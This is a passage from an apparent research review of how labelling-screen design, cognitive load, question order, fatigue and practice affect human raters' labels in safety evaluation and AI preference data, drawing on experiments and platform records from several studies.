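The group with complex items and rare violations determines how large the experiment must be. If a conversation takes two minutes, each rater judges 15 in half an hour and sees an average of 0.75 violations, so 100 raters would see 75 in total. With a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the standard error of the change in d-prime would be about 0.24, even if every judgement were independent. Only a fall of roughly half a standard deviation would be clearly detectable. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 400 raters in this group alone.

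A decline on simple items would contradict the working memory explanation, but either boredom or attention exhausted by continuous watching could have caused it. To separate these possibilities, the researchers could give the simple-item groups another half-hour, this time on complex conversations, and compare them with rested raters who have had the same training. Raters who were only bored should do about as well as the rested ones once the work becomes more interesting, while raters with exhausted attention should do worse from the first conversation.

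## Experiments that change the labelling screen or the load on the judge

Cognitive load theory's central prediction for labelling is that a poor layout causes errors on complex items and hardly any on simple ones. Testing this requires showing raters the same items on different screens, which few researchers have done. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the design of these screens more of an art than a science, because the effect of small changes on people's choices is not well studied. The most thorough experiments come from survey researchers, who already knew that the order and wording of questions can change people's answers.

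### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 raters in the United States to one of five layouts. Each rater labelled up to 50 tweets as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three raters labelled each tweet in every layout, and all five layouts used the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
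|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of tweets labelled hateful was a quarter higher with layout D than with layout A. Two teams measuring the same AI model with these two screens could report quite different violation rates.

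The experiment can't show which team would be right. Kern and colleagues did not treat any set of labels as correct, because people reasonably disagree about what counts as hate speech. If a third of the tweets were truly hateful, layout D would give about the right total and layout A would miss many. If the true share were 27 per cent, layout D would produce false alarms. The layouts may also have changed only the raters' threshold for calling a tweet hateful, and not their ability to tell hateful tweets from others. The results show that layout affects labels, but not that any layout makes raters less accurate.

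Extraneous load is a poor explanation for the low figures with layout A. A tweet and two short definitions probably fit in working memory, even though raters must consider both definitions at once. The results also don't fit simple overload. If overloaded raters made random errors in both directions, both shares would move towards 50 per cent. Layout A's offensive share is the closest to 50, but its hateful share is the furthest away.

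Satisficing fits better, because a rater allowed to tick several boxes can tick one and move on, which lowers both shares, whereas separate screens require an answer to each question. Kern and colleagues suggest this explanation and two others. Hate speech came first in the list of options, which may have affected what raters chose, and seeing both labels together may have made raters focus on the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these causes, and Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included a sixth layout with the options in reverse order.

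The instructions may have contributed too. They defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements for hate speech, yet also said that some tweets contain both. A careful rater using layout A could conclude from the definition that only one box should apply.

With layouts D and E, raters flagged less on their second pass through the tweets. They labelled 59.0 per cent of them offensive when that question came first and 54.4 per cent when it came second. They labelled 33.5 per cent as hate speech when that question came first and 31.8 per cent when it came second. Kern and colleagues suspect boredom and fatigue, and a later analysis by members of the group found a small decline in flagging as raters progressed. Habituation is just as plausible, because the raters had already read every tweet once.

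### When one answer saves a question

The same group found a larger order effect in an earlier experiment, probably because some answers saved raters work. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*. They had 1,007 raters label the same 20 tweets. Some raters chose the best of three categories on one screen. Others answered a yes-or-no question, then a second one only if their first answer left the category open. Half of the six versions also had a "don't know" option.

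Kern and colleagues report the shares of tweets labelled hateful and offensive. The offensive share must exclude hateful tweets, because in the version that asked about offensive language first, raters could label a tweet hateful only after calling it offensive. Adding the two shares therefore gives the total flagged:

| Questions | Hateful | Offensive only | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen with three categories | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
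| Hate speech first; offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first; hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

Both changes were toward the quicker answer. When the hate speech question came first, answering "yes" finished the tweet, and the share labelled hateful rose. When the offensive language question came first, answering "no" finished it, and the total flagged fell. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a similar result, in which people corrected AI-suggested labels less often if they also had to supply the right value.

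A change in what the questions meant could also explain the pattern. Some raters may have called a nasty tweet hateful because the first screen offered no milder label. Others may have thought that hate speech did not count as offensive language, answered "no" and never seen the question about hate. But the 2023 experiment somewhat supports the shortcut explanation. In layouts B and C, raters had to answer both questions, so neither answer saved any work. The order of the questions changed the hateful share by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different tweets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

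Item order had a larger effect than any of the layouts. Eckman and colleagues report that raters labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51 per cent of the time after milder tweets, but only 33 per cent of the time after more hateful ones. The screen was the same, so extraneous load can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is contrast, because a tweet seems milder after a worse one. Showing raters all of one model's responses before another's could therefore create a difference between the two models' ratings.

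### Effects on the classifiers

Kern and colleagues tested whether layout effects carry over to AI systems by training BERT, a language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout. They trained it on 2,250 tweets, tested it on the other 750, and averaged the results of ten runs. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of tweets with a given label that the model identifies and the share of tweets without it that the model leaves unlabelled.

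When they tested the models on labels from all five layouts, the models trained on layout A did worst on offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2 per cent, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 per cent for the others. These models also did worst on each layout's labels separately, including those from layout A, so their low score wasn't just because most of the test labels came from other layouts. The labels from layout A may have been less consistent, which would happen if some raters ticked every box that applied and others ticked only one. For hate speech, the models trained on layout C scored lowest (68.1 per cent) and those trained on layout B scored highest (70.4 per cent).

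The models trained on layout A also made different predictions about offensive language. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 to 0.75 between their predictions and those of the other models, but 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four. Some of this difference may come from the raters, since a different group used each layout. A second group using layout A would have shown how much.

The layout used to collect the test labels also affected scores. Models that detect offensive language scored lower on test labels from layout D than on those from layout E, so an evaluator could change a classifier's score just by collecting the test labels on a different screen.

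### Two screen designs tested for accuracy

In *Crowdsourcing, Cognitive Load, and User Interface Design*, Rahmanian and Davis (2013) tested the theory on paid online workers, using a task with correct answers. Workers judged how similar ten images were to another image, and the researchers compared their combined ranking with an established one. On one screen, workers gave each image a position from 1 to 10. On another they dragged the images into order, and on a third they scored each image's similarity from 1 to 5. Rahmanian and Davis conclude that complex and poorly designed screens reduced the quality of the work and delayed its completion.

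This is weak evidence about extraneous load, because raters made a different kind of judgement on each screen. Scoring ten images from 1 to 5 forces ties, while dragging them into order requires a decision between every pair. The delay is even harder to interpret because it included the time before anyone accepted the job, so an unattractive task could take longer to finish even if it was no harder.

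*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) asked 160 people which of two AI responses was more helpful and varied how the responses were displayed. The usual screen shows both responses in full. The new screen splits each response into short factual claims, fades those that seem less relevant to the user's question, and links similar claims across the two responses. With the new screen, accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, but each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average. When raters were unsure, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 points.

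The links save people some searching, like the integrated layouts in the split-attention experiments. In a further test with 36 people, the links reduced the effort of comparing the responses. This makes the study the best evidence here that reducing extraneous load improves judgements. But a screen that only reduced searching should also save time, and people took 18 seconds longer. This suggests that they read more closely or checked more, which could have improved their accuracy by itself. The fading makes the text easier to read, but it also gives raters a hint about which claims matter.

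This study measures accuracy as agreement with the choices recorded in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between AI responses. The original raters compared full responses, so the measure shows how well the new screen reproduces their judgements. Shi and colleagues warn that their design is unsuitable for judging the tone or coherence of a whole response. That would limit its use in safety work, where a response may make only accurate claims and still be cruel to someone in distress.

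### When careful labelling pays off

Telling raters to slow down changes how much effort they make but barely changes the layout. Chang, Yang and Igarashi (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles*, asked 24 people to label 300 images each. Twelve had to work quickly and guess when unsure, with a five-second timer as a reminder. The other twelve had no timer, were told to take care, and received one and a half times the pay.

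| Images | Accuracy, quick | Accuracy, careful | Time per 100, quick | Time per 100, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 97.6% | 4 min 23 s | 4 min 42 s |
| Clothing | 72.1% | 76.8% | 5 min 6 s | 6 min 58 s |
| Handwritten Japanese letters | 58.1% | 60.1% | 5 min 37 s | 10 min 13 s |

Chang and colleagues conclude that careful labelling improves accuracy only when items are moderately difficult. For clothing, simple classifiers trained on the careful labels were also 2 to 5 points more accurate than those trained on the quick ones. The benefit might peak at moderate difficulty because extra time is unnecessary for recognising a clear 7 and doesn't help someone who can't read the letter.

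But the experiment had only twelve people in each group, too few to establish this pattern. The gain for clothing is barely statistically significant. For the letters, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8, which includes the gain found for clothing. Careful labelling may therefore help just as much with very difficult images.

The advantage for clothing also appeared only in the second half of the task. Over the first 50 images, the two groups were about equally accurate, with quick raters at 73.2 per cent and careful ones at 73.7 per cent. Over the next 50, the quick raters scored 71 per cent and the careful ones 80 per cent, although the careful raters had become faster. Taking care seems to have helped people learn the categories, which fits the theory's prediction that practice lowers load. But the results give little evidence about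 extraneous load, because the quick group was following an instruction to satisfice, and the timer and lower pay gave it further reasons to hurry.

### Stricter rules and different rating formats

Stricter labelling rules can change how raters work even when they use the same software. In *Characterizing Time Spent in Video Object Tracking Annotation Tasks*, Rechkemmer, Williams and colleagues (2023) gave 40 full-time raters in India an hour to mark vehicles in a video. Half marked every motor vehicle. The other half marked only those that met several further conditions, such as being in the camera car's lane or an adjacent one, and having their brake lights on at some point in the video. Within each half, some raters used a single label and others chose among five vehicle types.

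Raters with the stricter rules stepped back through the video an average of 961 times, compared with 429 for the others. Under cognitive load theory, the extra rules would count as intrinsic load, because they are part of the task, and stepping back would be a way to avoid relying on memory. A simpler explanation is that the rules changed what raters had to find out. A single frame can't show whether a car brakes later, so even someone with a perfect memory would have to look at other frames. The stricter rules also left fewer vehicles to mark. The study measured actions and time, so it can't show whether the extra load caused errors.

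One result from the same study does not fit the idea that practised raters rely less on guidance. Experienced raters left the labelling window 13 times on average, compared with 6 times for less experienced raters. Rechkemmer and colleagues suggest that the experienced raters were checking the instructions, but the software did not record what raters did outside the window. The difference was also not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

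Changing the question format has a more obvious effect on workload. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked 10 adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. Each person watched videos of the robot and gave feedback in three ways. A questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and free comments in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method, choosing between two robot behaviours at a time, required up to 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped it after 30 minutes, when people had completed about 41.

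People reported a lower workload for giving free comments than for comparing pairs on every part of the NASA Task Load Index. But the sessions with pairs lasted almost five times as long and required dozens of judgements, so the difference may reflect the amount of work. It does not show that a single comparison is harder than a single comment. For people with limited movement, some of the burden was also physical. One person reported severe fatigue when giving free comments straight after the pairs, which raised the group's average effort and frustration scores.

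The study did not test which format recorded people's preferences most accurately. The formats also give safety evaluators different information. A comment can explain what is wrong with a response, but a choice between two responses shows only which is better, and both may be unsafe. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares six rating and ranking formats on text summaries and image colours, using a much larger group of 360 people. It treats measuring preferences as a problem of interface design first and of statistical modelling second.

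### A complicated conversation before a decision

Experimenters can also add load from a separate task, without changing the decision or how it is presented. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, did this with 1,648 people. Everyone talked to a chatbot and then made a decision on an unrelated subject. In the simple version, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the complex version, it described four performers in terms of one another. For instance, the second did twice as many shows as the first, and the third earned half as much as the first. People had to work out the details of the fourth performer and remember them until after the decision.

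Three of the decisions tested framing, the effect of describing the same choice differently. The other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. Pilli and Nallur measured each bias with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. A value of 0.2 is roughly the difference between 50 and 60 per cent, and a value of 0.73 is roughly the difference between 50 and 83 per cent.

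| Decision | Bias after simple chat | Bias after complex chat |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: choosing between two risky plans | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Framing: travel choice with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Framing: restaurant distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Status quo: budget | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Status quo: investment | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Status quo: college job | 0.46 | 0.58 |

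The complex chat raised reported mental demand by about one standard deviation. Pilli and Nallur conclude that it strengthened two of the framing effects and left status quo bias unchanged. If the same happens to raters, a long, tangled conversation could introduce a systematic error by making their labels depend more on whether the guidelines ask them to flag harmful responses or to approve safe ones.

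The statistics support this conclusion only weakly. For the environmental message after the simple chat, the reported confidence interval excludes zero (0.019 to 0.432) but the p-value is 0.39, so at least one of them must be wrong. The p-values fit groups of about 46 people, roughly the size the design would give if each person in the framing study made one decision. With groups of that size, the increase for risky plans is suggestive but not statistically significant, and the increase for the environmental message could easily be chance.

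Satisficing and changes in the question are less of a problem here, because both groups faced the same decisions. The main uncertainty is which part of the complex chat had an effect. Pilli and Nallur describe its load as intrinsic and germane, which is reasonable for the chat itself. But the fourth performer's fee is irrelevant to the later decision and takes up memory during it, so at that point it is closer to extraneous load. The arithmetic may also have tired or annoyed people. A third group could do the same arithmetic without having to remember the answer. If its bias were as strong, the load on memory during the decision would not be the cause.

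### Layout and difficulty in the same experiment

None of these experiments varies layout and complexity separately while measuring accuracy, so the theory's central prediction remains untested for raters. Shi and colleagues come closest. They found a gain of 4.7 points overall and 6.4 points on judgements people were unsure about. If half the judgements were uncertain, the gain on the rest would be about 3 points. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but people can be unsure because two responses are equally good or the topic is unfamiliar, neither of which makes an item complex in the theory's sense. Judgements that people feel sure about may also leave less room for improvement.

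*Much Ado About Time* (2016) found what looks like the opposite pattern. Raters answered either 3 or 26 questions about a video on each screen. Grouping the questions helped only on the screen with 3, where raters were faster and their positive answers were more often correct, although they missed slightly more. The longer list may not be more complex in cognitive load theory's sense, because 26 separate questions need not interact, so the theory may not predict a larger benefit from grouping them.

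*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) tested several kinds of highlighting on one set of tasks, then repeated the experiment with more cognitively demanding versions. This is close to the required design, but the study also varied whether workers could trust the highlights. Because good highlights show where the answer is and bad ones mislead, their effect on accuracy would not be a clean measure of extraneous load.

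A proper test would not need unusually many raters. Half would have the policy in another tab and half would have it beside the text, and everyone would judge both simple and complex items. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the accuracy of individual raters had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points for clothing and 1.5 for digits. If accuracy varied as much on complex and simple items respectively, about 60 raters per layout would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a layout that lowers accuracy by 3 points more on complex items than on simple ones. Simple items as easy as the digits would leave little room to see an improvement. If the simple items were near misses instead, scores would vary more, and the experiment would need about 110 raters per layout. That total of 220 is less than a quarter of the number who labelled tweets for Kern and colleagues.

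## Records of how labels change over hours, days and weeks

Layout experiments usually keep each rater for one short session, but a real labelling campaign can last for months. Labelling platforms record who gave each label and when, so researchers can check whether quality declines during ordinary work. The largest of these records shows almost no decline.

### Nine million image labels

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) analysed about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether those questions and answers were right. They wrote the descriptions over nine months and did the other two kinds of work over three months. The accuracy analysis covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, each of which took three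 or four minutes and produced several labels.

| Task | People with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

For the first two tasks, accuracy is the share of a person's sentences that a majority of other people judged to be correct. For the checking task, accuracy is the rater's agreement with the majority, so it would miss any drift the raters shared. But when new raters repeated 15,000 of the majority decisions six months later, they reached the same answer 99.3 per cent of the time, so a large shared drift is unlikely.

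Individual raters' accuracy was steady too. A person's average accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the overall average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points.

As people went on, they reused more of their phrases, a decline that the accuracy measure did not capture. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82 to 78 per cent in the descriptions and from 61 to 54 per cent in the questions. Hata and colleagues estimated that about 7 per cent of the people describing images and 2 per cent of those writing questions were satisficing, writing sentences general enough to fit almost any picture. A safety rater could similarly justify every label with one stock comment, and a check of the labels alone would not reveal it.

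Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether people were doing only the minimum required. They paid people only if they got enough test questions right, and randomly set the standard at 70 or 96 per cent. People with the lower standard still scored about 93 to 94 per cent, so they were not aiming for the minimum. The higher standard mainly made people leave. Of the 267 people who had to reach 96 per cent and could see their own score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

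### How a flat line can hide tired raters

These results are good evidence that people who choose to keep doing simple image tasks do not get much worse over weeks. They are weaker evidence on whether raters get worse over a single morning, because Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each person's whole career on the task. The median person describing images completed 349 tasks, so the last tenth of their career was about 35 tasks, or more than two hours of work, which could span several sessions. If accuracy fell steadily from 98 to 90 per cent in every session and recovered overnight, each tenth of a long career would still average about 94 per cent, and the results would show no decline.

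A team could look for this kind of fatigue by comparing the last half-hour of one session with the first half-hour of the next. The rater has had no practice in between, so a jump in accuracy would suggest recovery. The team would have to set the finishing time in advance, because raters who stop when they notice themselves making mistakes will always seem to finish badly.

The freedom to stop causes a second problem. Suppose that 100 raters start work, that each loses 2 percentage points of accuracy per hour, and that the less accurate ones leave earlier:

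| Raters | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who stay for three hours | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 30 who stay for two hours | 90% | 88% | – |
| 30 who stay for one hour | 82% | – | – |
| Average of everyone still working | 89.6% | 90.9% | 91.0% |

Everyone who stays gets worse, yet the average rises. A manager who looked only at the bottom row might lengthen the sessions.

*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes the same thing happening in real data from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website where the person asking can accept one answer as the best. Across all sessions, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted. But among sessions of the same length, such as those with exactly four answers, each successive answer was less likely to be accepted. The trends differ because people who wrote more answers in one sitting also wrote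 better ones, and they made up more of the later data.

Lerman recommends comparing only sessions of equal length, and gives a test for whether this is necessary. The researcher shuffles the data so that position in the session is random. If the pooled trend survives but the trends within each session length disappear, the pooled trend comes from the mixture of people. This happened with the Stack Exchange data.

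In Hata and colleagues' data, each person who completed 100 tasks counts at both the start and the end, so the mix of people stays the same throughout. But the data exclude anyone who tired quickly and left after 60 tasks. In the checking task, the analysis covers fewer than 5 per cent of the people who took part, although those people did two-thirds of the work. An employee on an eight-hour shift can't leave when tired, and may be more like the people who left than the people who stayed.

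### Two hundred pictures and fifty tweets

Dropout is much less of a problem when everyone labels the same number of items. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined an older dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as ships and cats. The correct answers were known, and average accuracy was 94.9 per cent. Only 18 workers (0.7 per cent) became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 pictures and the second 100, and nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks.

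One of these people was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another briefly fell to about 15 per cent accuracy and returned to their earlier level during the same session. The second pattern looks more like distraction than lost capacity, because lost capacity should not return while the person keeps working. However, a count of large falls can't rule out a small decline in the average rater. The pictures were also easy, and at five seconds each the session would have taken less than 18 minutes.

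Text labels show a small but more general change. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed labels from 908 raters, who had each checked up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, across five screen layouts. Raters were less likely to flag a tweet the later it came. On the fitted trend, the last tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be called hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be called offensive.

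Nobody knows the correct labels, so raters may have missed more at the end or flagged too much at the beginning. Beck and colleagues put the tweets in a random order, but all 15 people who labelled a given batch saw the same order. With 60 batches, only 60 different tweets ever appeared in last place. If the tweets near the end happened to be milder, the trend would slope downwards without any change in the raters.

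The reported statistics understate this risk because they treat the 44,550 labels as independent. If the share of raters who call a tweet hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, luck in the ordering alone would give the difference between first and last place a standard error of about 1.9 points. The fall of 2.8 points for hate speech could easily be luck, but the fall of 4.5 points for offensive language probably is not. All ten trends (two labels in five layouts) point downwards, but this adds little evidence because every layout used the same order. Kern and colleagues found that raters flagged less on their second pass through these tweets, which is better evidence of a real change because it compares different groups' labels for the same tweets.

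The cause is unclear. The share of tweets labelled offensive fell by 0.12 points per tweet among raters whose layout had 50 screens, and by between 0.02 and 0.14 points among those whose layouts had 100. Beck and colleagues found no meaningful difference between these declines, which counts against tiredness from clicking through screens. People in vigilance experiments report fewer signals as they learn that signals are rare, but these raters called more than half of the tweets offensive. Habituation fits better, since insults become less shocking with repetition. Beck and colleagues favour fatigue or boredom, but their data can't distinguish these from habituation.

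### Seven batches of Setswana tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled the same 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training, they worked through seven batches of about 500 between March and May. Kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64).

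This version of kappa assumes that, with five labels, chance agreement is one in five. On that basis, two raters gave the same label to about 94 per cent of tweets in the first batch and 68 per cent in the last. But nearly all the tweets were labelled negative, neutral or positive, so chance agreement was closer to 38 per cent. Correcting for that would lower kappa for the last batch to roughly 0.48.

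Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs of what they call autopilot, in which the students stopped thinking about each tweet. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the rise was clearest for two of the three students.

Runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If the labels follow one another at random, the average run is

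1 / (1 − the chance that two labels match).

With the mix of labels in the final dataset, this gives 1 / (1 − 0.38) = 1.6. If a rater used one label for 60 per cent of tweets, another for 30 and a third for 10, the result would be 1.9. A student who became more willing to call tweets neutral could therefore produce the longer runs while reading every tweet carefully. Previous labels can also influence the next one. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reports this effect in three other datasets.

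Speed did not explain the fall in agreement. The median time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 in the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. Students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. Flagging fast raters would therefore not have helped a team find tired ones here.

The academic calendar is a more promising explanation. The fifth batch overlapped the end of a university quarter, when students have many tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. The students spread their work over more and more days, and in the seventh batch the first and last labels for a tweet were more than 20 days apart on average. They may have been tired from studying or had less time for the labelling. Neither is fatigue from the labelling itself, which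 is what cognitive load theory would have to explain.

### Why labels a minute apart agreed almost perfectly

The strongest pattern in the Setswana data is the time between the first and last of the three labels for a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

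Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and a similar understanding of borderline cases. That seems insufficient to explain a kappa of 0.98. Energy changes little in half an hour, yet kappa was only 0.80 when the labels were between one minute and one hour apart.

The students may have been talking to each other as they labelled. They were supposed to work independently, and the software hid their labels from one another, but it could not stop them from sitting together. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three students who label the same tweet within a minute of each other are at most about seven tweets apart in the list. This happened for 901 tweets, which is much more likely if they were working side by side than if they kept the same pace by chance.

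People usually agree even with themselves less often than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, repeated the task three days later, and preferred the same response both times in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters judged sentences from research papers, with hidden repeats among them. One gave the same label again to 61 of 80 sentences and the other to 67. These tasks differ from labelling sentiment, but Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the line between negative and neutral Setswana tweets as truly ambiguous, which makes near-perfect independent agreement hard to believe.

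If the students conferred early on and worked apart later, agreement could have fallen sharply without anyone becoming a worse rater. At the kappas in the table, a batch would score about 0.92, as the first one did, if two-thirds of its tweets had labels within a minute of each other and the rest within a day. A batch in which each tweet's labels were more than a day apart would score 0.65, close to the last batch's 0.60. This calculation can't settle the cause, because many of the widely spaced labels came from the late batches, which may have had low agreement for other reasons. A fairer test would compare closely and widely spaced labels within the same batch.

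Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all raters finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label together in shared online sessions. Either would probably raise kappa. But if shared sessions work by letting raters confer, three labels give little more information than one, and the team loses its main way of noticing errors. Including tweets with known answers in every batch would show whether accuracy also improved.

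### Time of day at Microsoft Bing

Changes in a rater's day can affect their labels even when they are well trained and have no reason to rush. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes such changes in records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Raters around the world rated how well a web page answered a search, from "bad" to "perfect", and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The raters had passed a test on long guidelines, had their work audited and were paid by the hour.

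| Influence on the score | Size, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | from −3.8 to +2.7 |
| Day of the week | from −1.0 to +1.2 |
| Each further hour of a session | +1.1 |
| Difference between raters at the lower and upper quartiles | 13 to 15 |

Scores were lowest between two and six in the morning and highest in the early afternoon. Changes to the search engine usually move the average by a few points at most, so a team that had one version rated at three in the morning and another at lunchtime could mistake the effect of the hour for an improvement in the search engine. This can easily happen when a team collects ratings for a new system later than those for the old one.

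During a session, scores rose by about one point per hour, successive scores became more alike, and raters spent less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as mental fatigue, because a tired rater may assume that a page is adequate instead of checking it. This is plausible, but there were no correct answers to show whether the later scores were wrong. The drift also varied with the time of day. It was strongest around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but at night scores fell as the session went on, which doesn't fit the idea that tiredness simply makes raters generous.

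Anchoring also affects labels at the start of a session. When the first page in a session got a "perfect", later pages were 47 per cent more likely than usual to get one, and a first score of "bad" made later "bad" scores 9 per cent more likely. The effect wore off after about ten pages, so comparing the first few labels with the last few would mix anchoring with fatigue.

Some changes appear between days but not within them. In April 2021 one of Bing's measures, which normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day, dropped by almost 1.5. The drop was largest in a few countries, coincided with the start of a religious festival and disappeared when other labels replaced the original ones. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some raters were tired or hungry, but could not ask them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one rater labelled 5.6 per cent of sentences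 from recent papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Neither batch showed a trend within it. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, so that rater may have started looking for annoying sentences.

In these records, raters tend to become more approving within a session. Twitter raters flagged fewer tweets and Bing raters gave higher scores as the day went on, and breast-screening readers likewise recalled fewer women. A safety rater who drifted in the same way would make the last model in the queue look safer than the first. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a more specific drift, in which longer exposure to the content makes people who compare AI responses prefer those that validate the user unconditionally. This is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require keeping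 the mix of items constant as exposure grows.

### Practice against fatigue

Practice has the clearest effect in these records, mostly by making people faster. The people who checked questions for Hata and colleagues took 4.5 seconds per check at first and under 3.4 later, with no loss of accuracy. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), people judging statements about COVID-19 spent 299 seconds on the first statement and 180 on the eighth. Their judgements did not get worse, so the researchers conclude that people learned to work faster.

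Without a measure of quality, faster rating could mean that people had stopped trying. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that the time per document fell from 222 seconds in the first of four batches to 140 in the last. It acknowledges that the later raters may have paid less attention or put less effort into searching for evidence.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how practice affects the labelling of complex text. Twenty-five people read invented dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, that person used. They also wrote down the person's intentions and the possible consequences. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

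| | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement between non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Raters became 11 per cent faster, but the overall change in agreement was not statistically significant. They may have saved some of that time because they had read the dialogues before, but they also sped up during the two weeks of new dialogues. The experts, who were psychologists and communication specialists, listed an average of 3.3 consequences per dialogue the second time, up from 2.3, while non-experts barely changed. This suggests that practice helped people most when they already had relevant knowledge.

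Markiewicz and colleagues also gave an AI model 30 example dialogues with either the early or the late labels. The model's overlap with the raters' answers on other dialogues was 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones. The same raters supplied those answers, so the gain may partly come from the model picking up their habits, and it is weak evidence that the late labels were more correct.

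Raters became faster and more certain of their answers, yet reported more mental demand, effort and frustration. This is hard to reconcile with cognitive load theory, which predicts that practice lowers load. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that learning made people more aware of their own mistakes. Some raters may also have been doing more work on each dialogue, which would fit the experts' longer lists of consequences. Four weeks of labelling may also have worn raters out. If so, agreement stayed stable because the effects of practice and fatigue offset each other.

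The same could be true of the flat lines in Hata and colleagues' data, but practice and fatigue would have to cancel each other out almost exactly on three different tasks. It is more likely that both had little effect on the accuracy of people who could rest whenever they wanted.

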